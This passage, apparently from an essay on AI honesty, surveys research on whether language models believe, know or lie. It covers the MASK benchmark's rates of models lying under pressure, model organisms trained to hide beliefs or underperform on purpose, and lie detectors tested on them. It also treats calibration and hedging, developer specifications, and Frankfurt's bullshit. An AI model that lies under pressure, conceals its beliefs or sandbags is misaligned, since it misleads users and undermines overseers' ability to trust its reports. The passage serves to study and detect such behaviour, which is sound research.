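Belief is hard to remove from these definitions partly because it is tied to assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves may be true, since it often rains without people realising. But someone who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and in the second half she denies that she does. Radford could say that his contestant knew the date but didn't believe it, but the contestant couldn't sensibly have said this about himself.

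Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise this absurdity. Using 200 propositions, they told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether each made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

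The models accepted reworded versions no more often, so they weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words. Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When she was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 for models that didn't. The same change raised acceptance of coherent sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

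Zheng and colleagues also tested models on what a speaker may assert. Suppose the engineering evidence shows that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin believes it isn't. She can say it is safe if people should assert only what their evidence justifies, but she should say it isn't if they should assert only what they believe. Nearly all the models gave the answer that matches her belief. Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty also requires her to say what she believes.

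The models may be applying a rule described in their training data. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Most models were also inconsistent, often answering that one of Moore's sentences could have come from a speaker who, according to their other answers, would never have said it. Because all the questions were about Robin, the results don't show that a model believes its own assertions.

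### Statement and belief in the MASK benchmark

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, but what it compares with a model's statements is the model's beliefs. Ren and colleagues created it because many tests of honesty really measured accuracy, so models seemed to become more honest as they learned more facts. Their test has five steps:

1. *Choose a proposition.* An example is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers know the right answer.
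2. *Apply pressure.* They give the model a situation in which the truth is inconvenient, such as a press statement it has to write, and record its statement, S.
3. *Ask neutrally.* They ask the model about the same proposition three times without the pressure, to find its belief, B. For yes-no propositions, they add two indirect questions.
4. *Extract the answers.* Another language model reads each response and records what it commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
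5. *Compare.* If S differs from B, the model has lied. If B differs from the right answer, the model is inaccurate.

A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood is therefore inaccurate but honest, and one that contradicts a false belief is lying.

If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues conclude that it has no belief about the proposition, and they don't count anything it says about the proposition as a lie. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. This notion of belief resembles the default belief that von Klinski and colleagues use, except that the belief doesn't have to be correct.

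Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of them, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models also often evaded the question, so no model shown was clearly honest more than 46% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have long since replaced them. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty).

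The second correlation may overstate the problem. MASK counts lies as a share of all examples, including those where a model has no consistent belief and so can't lie. In a hypothetical example, two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs under pressure. If one has consistent beliefs about 60% of the propositions and the other about 90%, their lying rates will be 30% and 45%. Larger models may lie more often in MASK partly because they have more consistent beliefs to contradict.

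Researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic procedure 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases.

Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying but don't test for it. They write the scenarios so that anyone who says something false in them would plausibly be misleading someone. So in practice, a lie in MASK is a statement that contradicts a belief, much like a knowing falsehood.

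### Inferring belief without knowing the aim

Smith and colleagues doubt that such scenarios establish intent. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents in a facility under the White House. After an incident, the US president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, and described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins. MASK counts this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini may have been writing fiction, much as an actor can speak a false line without trying to fool the audience.

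Ren and colleagues anticipated this objection and excluded obviously fictional settings. But when Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how likely such prompts were in real use, most judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Asked to guess who had written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have suggested that the prompts were artificial, so the answers don't show what a model assumes when nobody asks. GPT-4o's confessions don't rule out role-play either, because an actor would also admit afterwards that the line was false.

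A prompt can also change what a model believes, and the model may then contradict its earlier answer sincerely. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. It gave up the claim more readily if the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They suspect that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity. A test that compared its answers with and without that prompt would have classified its claim to be Qwen as a lie.

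They explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two helps to predict the third. If a hungry dog runs to its bowl, it probably believes the bowl has food in it. This inference works because people have a good idea of what dogs want. Nobody has a comparable idea of what language models want, if they want anything. The mattress assistant's claim that a mattress relieves back pain is good evidence of what it believes if it aims to inform the customer, but not if it aims to sell.

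Researchers therefore can't simply drop intent and keep belief. MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, which assumes the model is trying to answer correctly when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues' second condition makes this assumption explicit by requiring that no competing incentive remain. Smith and colleagues accept that detecting known falsehoods may be easier than detecting strategic deception, but warn that falsehood in this sense is still "a belief-laden concept".

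The strict sense of "know" has a practical advantage. A model that gives the right code for an obscure medical term almost certainly has the information, whatever its aim, because a model trying to give a wrong code would be unlikely to produce the right one by accident. Researchers can therefore show that a model knows something without first showing that it is sincere. But this works only for right answers. A wrong answer could come from ignorance, a false belief or a lie, and to tell these apart researchers have to make assumptions about what the model was trying to do.

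### Models trained to lie

Researchers often test lie detectors on *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately trained to show some behaviour, such as lying. The researchers decide what the model is meant to conceal, but whether it is lying still depends on what it believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is not lying if it has come to believe it, or if it has learned to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false.

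Cooney and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to contradict. For three of the families, the original researchers had checked only behaviour. The evidence was best for the models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which were trained to act as though the user were a particular sex and to deny knowing it. Even so, on unfamiliar tasks, the model trained to treat the user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

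Earlier failures to detect lies in such models are therefore hard to interpret, because a detector that finds nothing may be working correctly if the model organism isn't lying. Successes are just as doubtful, since the detector may be responding to something other than lying.

Cooney's team trained 13 model organisms of their own, based on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. Because a model could learn to mention the belief without holding it, they also tested some models on tasks that required the belief, without asking about it.

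In one task, the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, whose verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's sex. A model organism trained to believe that the user was a woman chose the feminine endings, then denied knowing the user's sex when asked directly. On tasks like this, the older Qwen version of the models showed the intended belief 60% of the time, and the newer version 78%. Models trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

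The team then compared four lie detectors on these models and on 31 ordinary models prompted to lie. The table gives the median balanced accuracy for the two Qwen models when prompted to lie and for the model organisms. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the activations of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
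| A classifier using the model's yes-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, another language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the model organisms. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Across the 31 prompted models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones.

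The team acknowledges a circularity in the selection. To prove that a model organism is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed. Calling the hidden belief "knowledge" wouldn't help, because researchers would still have to show that the model had it.

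Auditors can avoid the problem by asking whether a model behaves harmfully instead of what it believes. Cooney's team distinguishes a strong hope, that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they will help auditors find harmful behaviour. For the weak hope, researchers need only show that a model organism misbehaves, for example by underperforming on English mathematics questions that it solves in other languages. A detector that flags this behaviour is useful whether the model is lying, following a habit or sincerely mistaken about itself.

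## Uncertain answers and the return to degrees of belief

The tests for lying described so far allow only for a model having a settled view or none. Ren and colleagues treated a model as having no belief if its neutral answers varied, so nothing it said on the subject could count as a lie. But a model that is 60% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia can still mislead someone by sounding certain or by claiming to have no idea.

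If knowing is a yes-or-no matter, this model should say "Canberra" if it knows the capital and "I don't know" if it doesn't. The first reply omits the 40% chance of error, and the second omits a useful guess. Wherever the line between knowing and not knowing is drawn, models with quite different levels of confidence will give the same reply. All-or-nothing belief has the same defect, so replacing "knows" with "believes" wouldn't be enough.

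The honest reply is a hedge, such as "I'm about 60% sure it's Canberra". It is honest because it matches the model's credence, and it would be just as honest if the capital were Sydney.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

Yang and colleagues, who took their definition of honesty from Confucius, needed a dividing line in order to train models. They worked mainly with a version of Meta's Llama 2. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the share that were right, which they call *expected accuracy*. The model counts as knowing the answer if

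expected accuracy ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers choose. For a known question, the training example was one of the model's own right answers. For an unknown one, it was an apology for not being able to answer.

In the main experiments τ was 0.1, so one right answer in ten was enough for a question to count as known. The table shows how much this choice affects the probability that a question counts as known, calculated for a model with a fixed chance of being right on each of ten independent attempts.

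| Chance of a right answer on each attempt | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 97% | 15% | Under 1% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 83% | 5% |
| 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 74% |

A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time almost certainly counts as knowing the answer under the lowest threshold and almost certainly doesn't under the highest. The low threshold keeps a model from refusing too many questions, but it also trains the model to answer some questions without expressing doubt even though it usually gets them wrong.

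Expected accuracy also measures how often a model is right, which can differ from how sure it is. A model that wrongly answered "Sydney" ten times out of ten would have an expected accuracy of zero, so training would teach it to say that it couldn't answer. If the model had no doubt about Sydney, saying that it couldn't answer would be dishonest.

Yang and colleagues judged the trained models by two scores. The *prudence score* covers questions that the model answered correctly neither before nor after training, and gives the share that it now declines. The *over-conservativeness score* is the share of the questions it used to get right that it now declines. The overall honesty score is

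½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that never declines to answer scores 50%. Training with the threshold raised the score to 69% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 61% for a prompt that merely allowed the model to admit ignorance.

Two other methods made more use of expected accuracy, and both did better. In one, the training examples for known questions began with a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident". This raised the honesty score to 74%, whether the confidence was in numbers or in words. The other method kept all ten samples and replaced each wrong answer with an apology, so a question that the model got right six times out of ten appeared in the training data with six right answers and four apologies. This method scored 76%, although a model trained this way might sometimes answer such a question and sometimes decline, without ever expressing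 60% confidence.

The difference was larger on 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, designed so that the model couldn't know the answers. The model trained with the threshold alone declined 34% of them, and the one trained to give a numerical confidence declined 87%. Information about degrees of confidence thus improved even the decision about whether to answer. But the scoring checked only for a right answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that was 60% sure and claimed to be 90% sure would not have scored lower. Yang and colleagues left the accuracy of the stated confidence to later work.

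### When to give a flat answer

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not need such a threshold, because it counts the most probable answer as honest. Under this rule, the weather reporter with credences of 0.40 for sun, 0.35 for cloud and 0.25 for fog may say "It was sunny" without qualification, although by its own estimate that is probably false.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that an uncertain agent could interpret a question in several ways. Someone who asks about the weather may want to know:

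- whether there is any answer the agent believes;
- how probable the agent considers each answer;
- what value the agent expects on average, if the answer is a number;
- what the agent's best guess is.

The rule assumes the last of these. Friedl and colleagues chose it because it is conceptually clearer and because language models normally make plain assertions instead of listing probabilities. The rule is reasonable if the listener knows the answer is only a best guess. People who ask a chatbot about the weather have usually not agreed to accept a best guess, and on the first interpretation the honest reply would be "no".

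Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess because ordinary tests reward it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

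They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's credence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

which simplifies to p − t > 0, or p > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only if its credence is above the target.

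With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but that corresponds to t = 2/3.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The weather reporter with a credence of 0.40 in sun should decline even at t = 0.5.

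Telling a model to answer "if you know" leaves open how sure it has to be, whereas a stated confidence target specifies this. The right target depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is usually greater for a prescription than for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to work out the actual harm for every question, but think that even an arbitrary target makes the grading fair if the model is told the target.

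Stating the target also lets researchers test a model's confidence without asking for a number. They can pose the same question with several targets and see where the model stops answering. A model that is 60% sure should answer at t = 0.5 and decline at t = 0.75. Kalai and colleagues call this pattern *behavioural calibration* and leave open whether existing models show it.

A model can also meet a high confidence target by giving a less specific answer. It may be very unsure that a birthday is 30 September but fairly sure that it is in autumn. For many questions, this is a more natural way to hedge than giving a percentage. Kalai and colleagues point out that it would sound odd for a model to say it was "1/365 certain" of a date. But the scoring rule still has only three outcomes, so a model that says "I don't know" at t = 0.75 might have a credence of 0.7 or 0.1.

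### Rewarding an accurate report of credence

To reward a model for the number it reports, researchers can use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its real credence. One of the oldest comes from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If a forecaster reports the probability r, the Brier penalty is

(r − x)²

where x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster whose real credence is p expects a penalty of

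p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p, so any other report makes the expected penalty larger. The table shows this for a model with a credence of 0.6.

| Reported probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
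| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Without the squaring, the model would do best to exaggerate. If the penalty were just the distance between r and x, the model's expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

A good score still doesn't prove that a model is honest. Suppose a model is 90% sure of half its answers and 30% sure of the other half, and that these credences are accurate. If it says "60%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right, but it misreports its credence every time. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for a model that reports 90% and 30%. An honest model can also be badly calibrated if the credences it accurately reports are too high.

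Yang and colleagues make the same distinction in their glossary, noting that a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest. Researchers normally measure calibration against the facts, whereas honesty concerns what the model has learned. Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model might even be calibrated only because it imitates a calibrated person.

Another limitation of scoring rules as a solution to ELK is that they make honesty the best strategy only for a forecaster who already wants a good score and will be scored. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that ELK is about how training shapes what an agent wants, because the agent also has to be honest after training, when nobody is scoring it. Predictable mistakes by the scorer would also favour the human simulator, as they do when answers are marked right or wrong.

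### Whether hedges match confidence

To find out whether a model's hedges are honest, researchers have to compare the confidence its words convey with the confidence it has. Words are hard to convert into numbers, since "probably" might mean 55% to one reader and 85% to another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) avoids this problem by showing the model a multiple-choice question with its earlier answer and having it choose one of ten confidence classes, each with a numeric range. These run from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), with "Likely" covering 0.6 to 0.7. The ranges make the reports easy to compare with other measures, though a model may hedge differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

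*MetaFaith*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Yona and colleagues, found that the hedges in models' ordinary prose mostly failed to reflect the models' own uncertainty. Simply prompting the models to express uncertainty helped only a little. Training methods that improve calibration against the facts sometimes made the hedges match the models' uncertainty less closely, as one would expect if calibration and honesty are different properties. Prompts based on how people reflect on their own thinking improved the match by up to 61%.

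Some of the mismatch may come from the way models write. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D matched how often each was right, and afterwards they matched less well. But even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can write overconfident sentences. If it spreads its probability over many possible birthdays and picks one at random, the reader sees a single date with no sign of doubt.

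Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for models trained only to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is calibrated in a fairly weak sense. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then it would no longer imitate its training text.

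### Doubts about measuring a model's credences

These comparisons depend on a good measure of the model's confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that researchers have one.

They first argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Researchers such as Lin and colleagues object to models merely imitating a calibrated person, because they want models to be honest about their own state. Imitation wouldn't matter if "the model is 75% confident" were only shorthand for a useful number that someone can get out of the model. The objection is therefore good evidence against the shorthand reading, at least when the subject is confidence.

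Keeling and Street consider it an open question whether models have credences at all. The success of probes shows that a model's activations contain information about which statements are true, but this information need not be a belief. If a model's desires happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could use those desires, rather than beliefs, to tell true statements from false ones.

Even if models have credences, Keeling and Street see problems with each of the usual ways to measure them. The simplest way is to ask the model, but it chooses its words partly at random. It might report 75% on one occasion and 90% on the next, so no single report is reliable.

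Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. Suppose a model is asked 100 times who directed *Fight Club*, and answers David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. It would seem to have a credence of 0.40 in Fincher. But the counts depend on the *temperature*, a setting that the user chooses. The model computes a score x for each possible next word and turns it into a probability:

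pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σ exp(xᵢ/T)

where T is the temperature. If each name were a single word and the shares were 40%, 35% and 25% at a temperature of 1, they would be about 62%, 32% and 6% at a temperature of 0.2. Close to zero, the model would answer "Fincher" every time. A credence should be a property of the model, so it shouldn't change when a user adjusts a setting.

Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the value normally used in training, and sampling from all possible words instead of only the most likely ones. This removes the distortion, but they say nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's credence in it. In people, the two often differ. Someone who was 60% sure that the capital was Canberra, and wanted to be right as often as possible, would say "Canberra" every time they were asked.

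The remaining method, which P(True) uses, reads the probabilities of the possible replies directly. The difficulty is that these are probabilities of words, and a credence is about whether something is so. Suppose a model that has to say whether Fincher directed the film gives these probabilities to its next word (the figures are invented):

| "Yes" | "Sure" | "No" | "Probably" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
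| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Its credence could be 0.40 if we count only "Yes", or 0.45 if we also count "Sure". If we exclude replies that neither affirm nor deny, it is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. But that ignores "Probably", which also expresses a view, and there is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of saying "Probably" with a 40% chance of saying "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all these figures.

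The measurements may still be useful despite these objections, just as a noisy thermometer still carries information about the temperature. Several methods that agreed across different wordings would be better evidence than any one of them. Keeling and Street allow that repeated sampling might work under the right conditions. They also note that the objections don't matter to someone who only wants reliable estimates, because a number can be calibrated whether or not it reports a mental state. The objections do matter for honesty, because a hedge can't be an honest report of a credence that doesn't exist.

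Another option is to define credence by an agent's choices. Many economists treat credences as a summary of an agent's preferences, without claiming that they are states inside its mind. On that view, a model that consistently answered at confidence targets below 0.6 and declined at targets above it would have a credence of 0.6. Keeling and Street think that most researchers want more than this, since they cite a model's credences to explain how it works. The definition would still be enough to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its behaviour.

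### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules combine the language of belief, knowledge and confidence. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude bases honesty on belief. Claude should sincerely assert only what it "believes" to be true. It should also be "calibrated", which includes not conveying its beliefs with more or less "confidence" than it has. Knowledge comes up mainly where Claude should acknowledge that it is uncertain or doesn't know. This account is close to Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty, but adds a requirement about credence.

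In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about "what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Here "knows" contrasts with "is uncertain about", so it seems to mean something like "is sure of". If "knows" required truth, the summary would leave out confident mistakes, which the model neither knows to be true nor is uncertain about.

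The emphasis on uncertainty is not new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the revision with the previous version and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the two philosophically and practically similar. "Express uncertainty" was already among the default behaviours that Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* listed from an earlier version. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

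1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Like a scoring rule, the ranking rewards hedging when the model is wrong and penalises it when the model is right. But it doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it doesn't settle whether a model that is 60% sure should hedge. Such a model should hedge only if hedging does at least one and a half times as much good when the answer is wrong as it does harm when the answer is right. Anthropic's rule doesn't depend on this ratio, because it requires the model's stated confidence to match its real confidence whatever the consequences.

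### The view that assertion requires knowledge

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the *knowledge norm of assertion*, the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. If he is right, "knows" is the correct word for the standard that unhedged statements have to meet, and no degree of belief, however high, is enough.

Lotteries provide some of the best evidence for the norm. If a friend has one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets, and nobody has announced the winner, the chance that the ticket has lost is 99.9999%. Yet it would be wrong to tell the friend flatly, "Your ticket lost." The natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know this. People also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", and "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds almost as absurd as Moore's sentence about belief.

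The norm is stricter than the rules based on probability. The table compares what each would let the weather reporter say.

| Credence in sun | Actual weather | Name the most probable answer | Answer only above t = 0.75 | Assert only what you know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, the highest of three | Sunny | "It was sunny" | "I don't know" | No flat answer |
| 0.60 | Sunny | "It was sunny" | "I don't know" | No flat answer |
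| 0.97 | Cloudy | "It was sunny" | "It was sunny" | No flat answer |

The last row is the main reason many philosophers reject the norm. A reporter with excellent evidence that it was sunny seems to do nothing wrong by saying so, even if the evidence was misleading. These philosophers prefer a rule that requires only belief or good evidence. Williamson replies that the reporter has broken the rule but has a good excuse, like someone who breaks a promise because their clock had stopped.

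This reply may well save the norm as a rule for assertion, but it also shows why the norm can't define honesty. The sincere reporter in the last row and a liar both assert something they don't know, but only the reporter believes it. A developer could reasonably train a model to make flat statements only when it knows, and still need the concept of belief to decide whether a false statement was dishonest.

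Hedged speech fits the knowledge norm if a speaker who hedges is asserting something weaker. "It was probably sunny" could mean that the evidence favours sun. That can be true even if the day was cloudy, and the reporter can know it without knowing that it was sunny. "I'm 60% sure that it was sunny" is a statement about the reporter itself, so the norm would still require knowledge, but of the reporter's own credence, or how strongly it believes that it was sunny.

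Other philosophers think that a hedge expresses a credence without describing it, much as "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. On this account, the hedge only has to match the speaker's credence, and the speaker doesn't have to know anything about its own state. The two accounts can differ on whether a hedge is true. Suppose the instrument readings favour sun, but the reporter misreads them and thinks sun unlikely. If it says "It was probably sunny" anyway to please a tourist office, the hedge is true on the first account but dishonest on both.

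## Telling ignorance, bullshit and lying apart

When a model's statement is false, neither its wording nor the confidence it expresses shows what went wrong. Suppose the mattress assistant tells a customer, "This mattress relieves back pain", although a good clinical trial has found that it doesn't. At least five states of the assistant could have produced the sentence:

- *No information.* The assistant has read nothing about this mattress and has filled the gap with something that mattress sellers often say.
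- *A sincere false belief.* It learned from the brochures that the mattress works.
- *Indifference to truth.* It says whatever sells mattresses, and would say this whether or not it was true.
- *A contrary belief.* It takes the mattress to be useless for back pain and is trying to make the customer think otherwise.
- *A requested role.* The customer runs a sales course and has asked the assistant to play a pushy salesman.

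Two simple experiments would help separate these states. One is to ask the assistant many times, in different words and when it has nothing to sell, whether the mattress relieves back pain, much as MASK does to find a model's beliefs. The other is to put the trial report into the assistant's instructions and see whether the sales pitch changes.

| State | Answers to the neutral question | Sales pitch after reading the trial report |
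|---|---|---|
| No information | They vary, or the assistant says that it doesn't know | Drops the claim |
| Sincere false belief | "Yes" | Probably drops the claim, unless the belief is very firm |
| Indifference | Could be anything | Doesn't change |
| Contrary belief | "No" | Keeps the claim and works around the report |
| Requested role | Whatever the assistant says out of character | Keeps the claim while the role lasts |

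### A decision procedure

An auditor could combine this evidence in four steps:

1. *Check for a requested role.* If the customer asked for a performance, and the assistant answers straight once it is over, the false sentence was part of the act. A role that only the shop assigned doesn't count, because the customer doesn't know about it.
2. *Ask the neutral question.* A stable "yes" suggests a sincere false belief. After a stable "no", go to step 4. If the answers vary, go to step 3.
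3. *Supply the missing information.* If the assistant drops the claim after reading the trial report, it was ignorant. If the report makes no difference, it is indifferent.
4. *Swap the report for a favourable one.* An indifferent assistant will write much the same pitch in both cases. A liar will quote the favourable report and steer the customer away from the unfavourable one, so its pitch will change even if its claim about back pain doesn't.

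If the assistant's answer is a stable "no", the claim contradicts what it believes, so MASK would count the claim as a lie whatever the result of step 4. The same assistant can also be indifferent to the truth, because indifference is a pattern across many statements and a single statement is enough to contradict a belief. Von Klinski and colleagues would also disagree with step 1, since they count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief.

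The neutral question is the weakest part of the procedure, because a model that lies about a subject whenever it comes up will give a stable false answer, and a model that always makes the same guess may do the same. The auditor should also check whether the assistant relies on its answer elsewhere, such as when it advises a clinic on which beds to buy for patients with back pain.

"Knows" is the right word for Step 3 of this procedure, which checks whether the assistant had the right information. A customer who bought the mattress might reasonably ask whether the assistant could have told the truth. But if one assistant has no information and another trusts the brochure, neither knows that the mattress is useless, and the auditor has to ask what each believes to tell them apart. "Knows" also doesn't separate a liar from an indifferent assistant that has read the trial report, because both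 may know the facts.

### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

The distinction between lying and indifference to the truth comes from *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* explains that Frankfurt's liar presents something he believes to be false as if it were true. The liar has to keep track of what he takes the truth to be in order to lead people away from it, while the bullshitter pays no attention to the truth.

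Lies and bullshit also deceive people about different things. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt, who writes that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, whereas bullshit misrepresents the speaker's "enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Bullshit can therefore be true and still deceive listeners, who think the speaker is trying to inform them when he is really trying to win votes or pass an exam.

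Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, repeats another philosopher's summary of Frankfurt's view as four conditions:

- The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true.
- She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
- She intends her audience not to realise that she is bullshitting.
- Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town's residents that they make it the wonderful place it is. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't need to convince anyone of it, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere.

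Philosophers have offered counterexamples to all four conditions, and the mattress assistant challenges two of them. It may believe that the mattress is useless and say the opposite, while being ready to praise any mattress in the shop, so its claim seems to be both a lie and bullshit. It is also not indifferent to what the customer believes, since the sale depends on that belief. Another passage from Frankfurt, which *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes, fits the assistant better. It describes bullshitters as people who want to manipulate opinions and care mainly about whether their words succeed in doing so.

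Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty allows bullshit. If the shop stocked only mattresses that the assistant believed in, the assistant would never state anything it didn't believe, even though it would have said the same about any others. An auditor who compared its statements with its beliefs would find nothing wrong until the shop stocked a mattress that the assistant didn't believe in.

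### Is everything ChatGPT writes bullshit?

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They reject the usual word for its false statements, "hallucinations", because it suggests the program is trying to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. They also think these statements should not be called lies.

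"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit, both of which involve indifference to truth. *Hard bullshit* also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, and *soft bullshit* doesn't.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, and so produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has intentions, they presumably match its design, and according to the paper, its designers built it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. True sentences often serve this purpose, because people write a lot of them, but truth isn't the aim. The argument also covers ChatGPT's correct answers, because the same process produces them.

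"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. ChatGPT's function is to imitate a person in conversation, which gives users a false impression of what they are talking to. If a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what it is doing. The paper acknowledges that this argument depends on disputed views about the mind.

One objection to calling ChatGPT a bullshitter is that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that rocks don't produce text that looks like assertion. Fisher doesn't think this is enough. Indifference might be an attitude, which something without a mind couldn't have. More seriously, something without a mind may not be a speaker. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If ChatGPT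 isn't a speaker either, it makes no claims whose truth it could be indifferent to.

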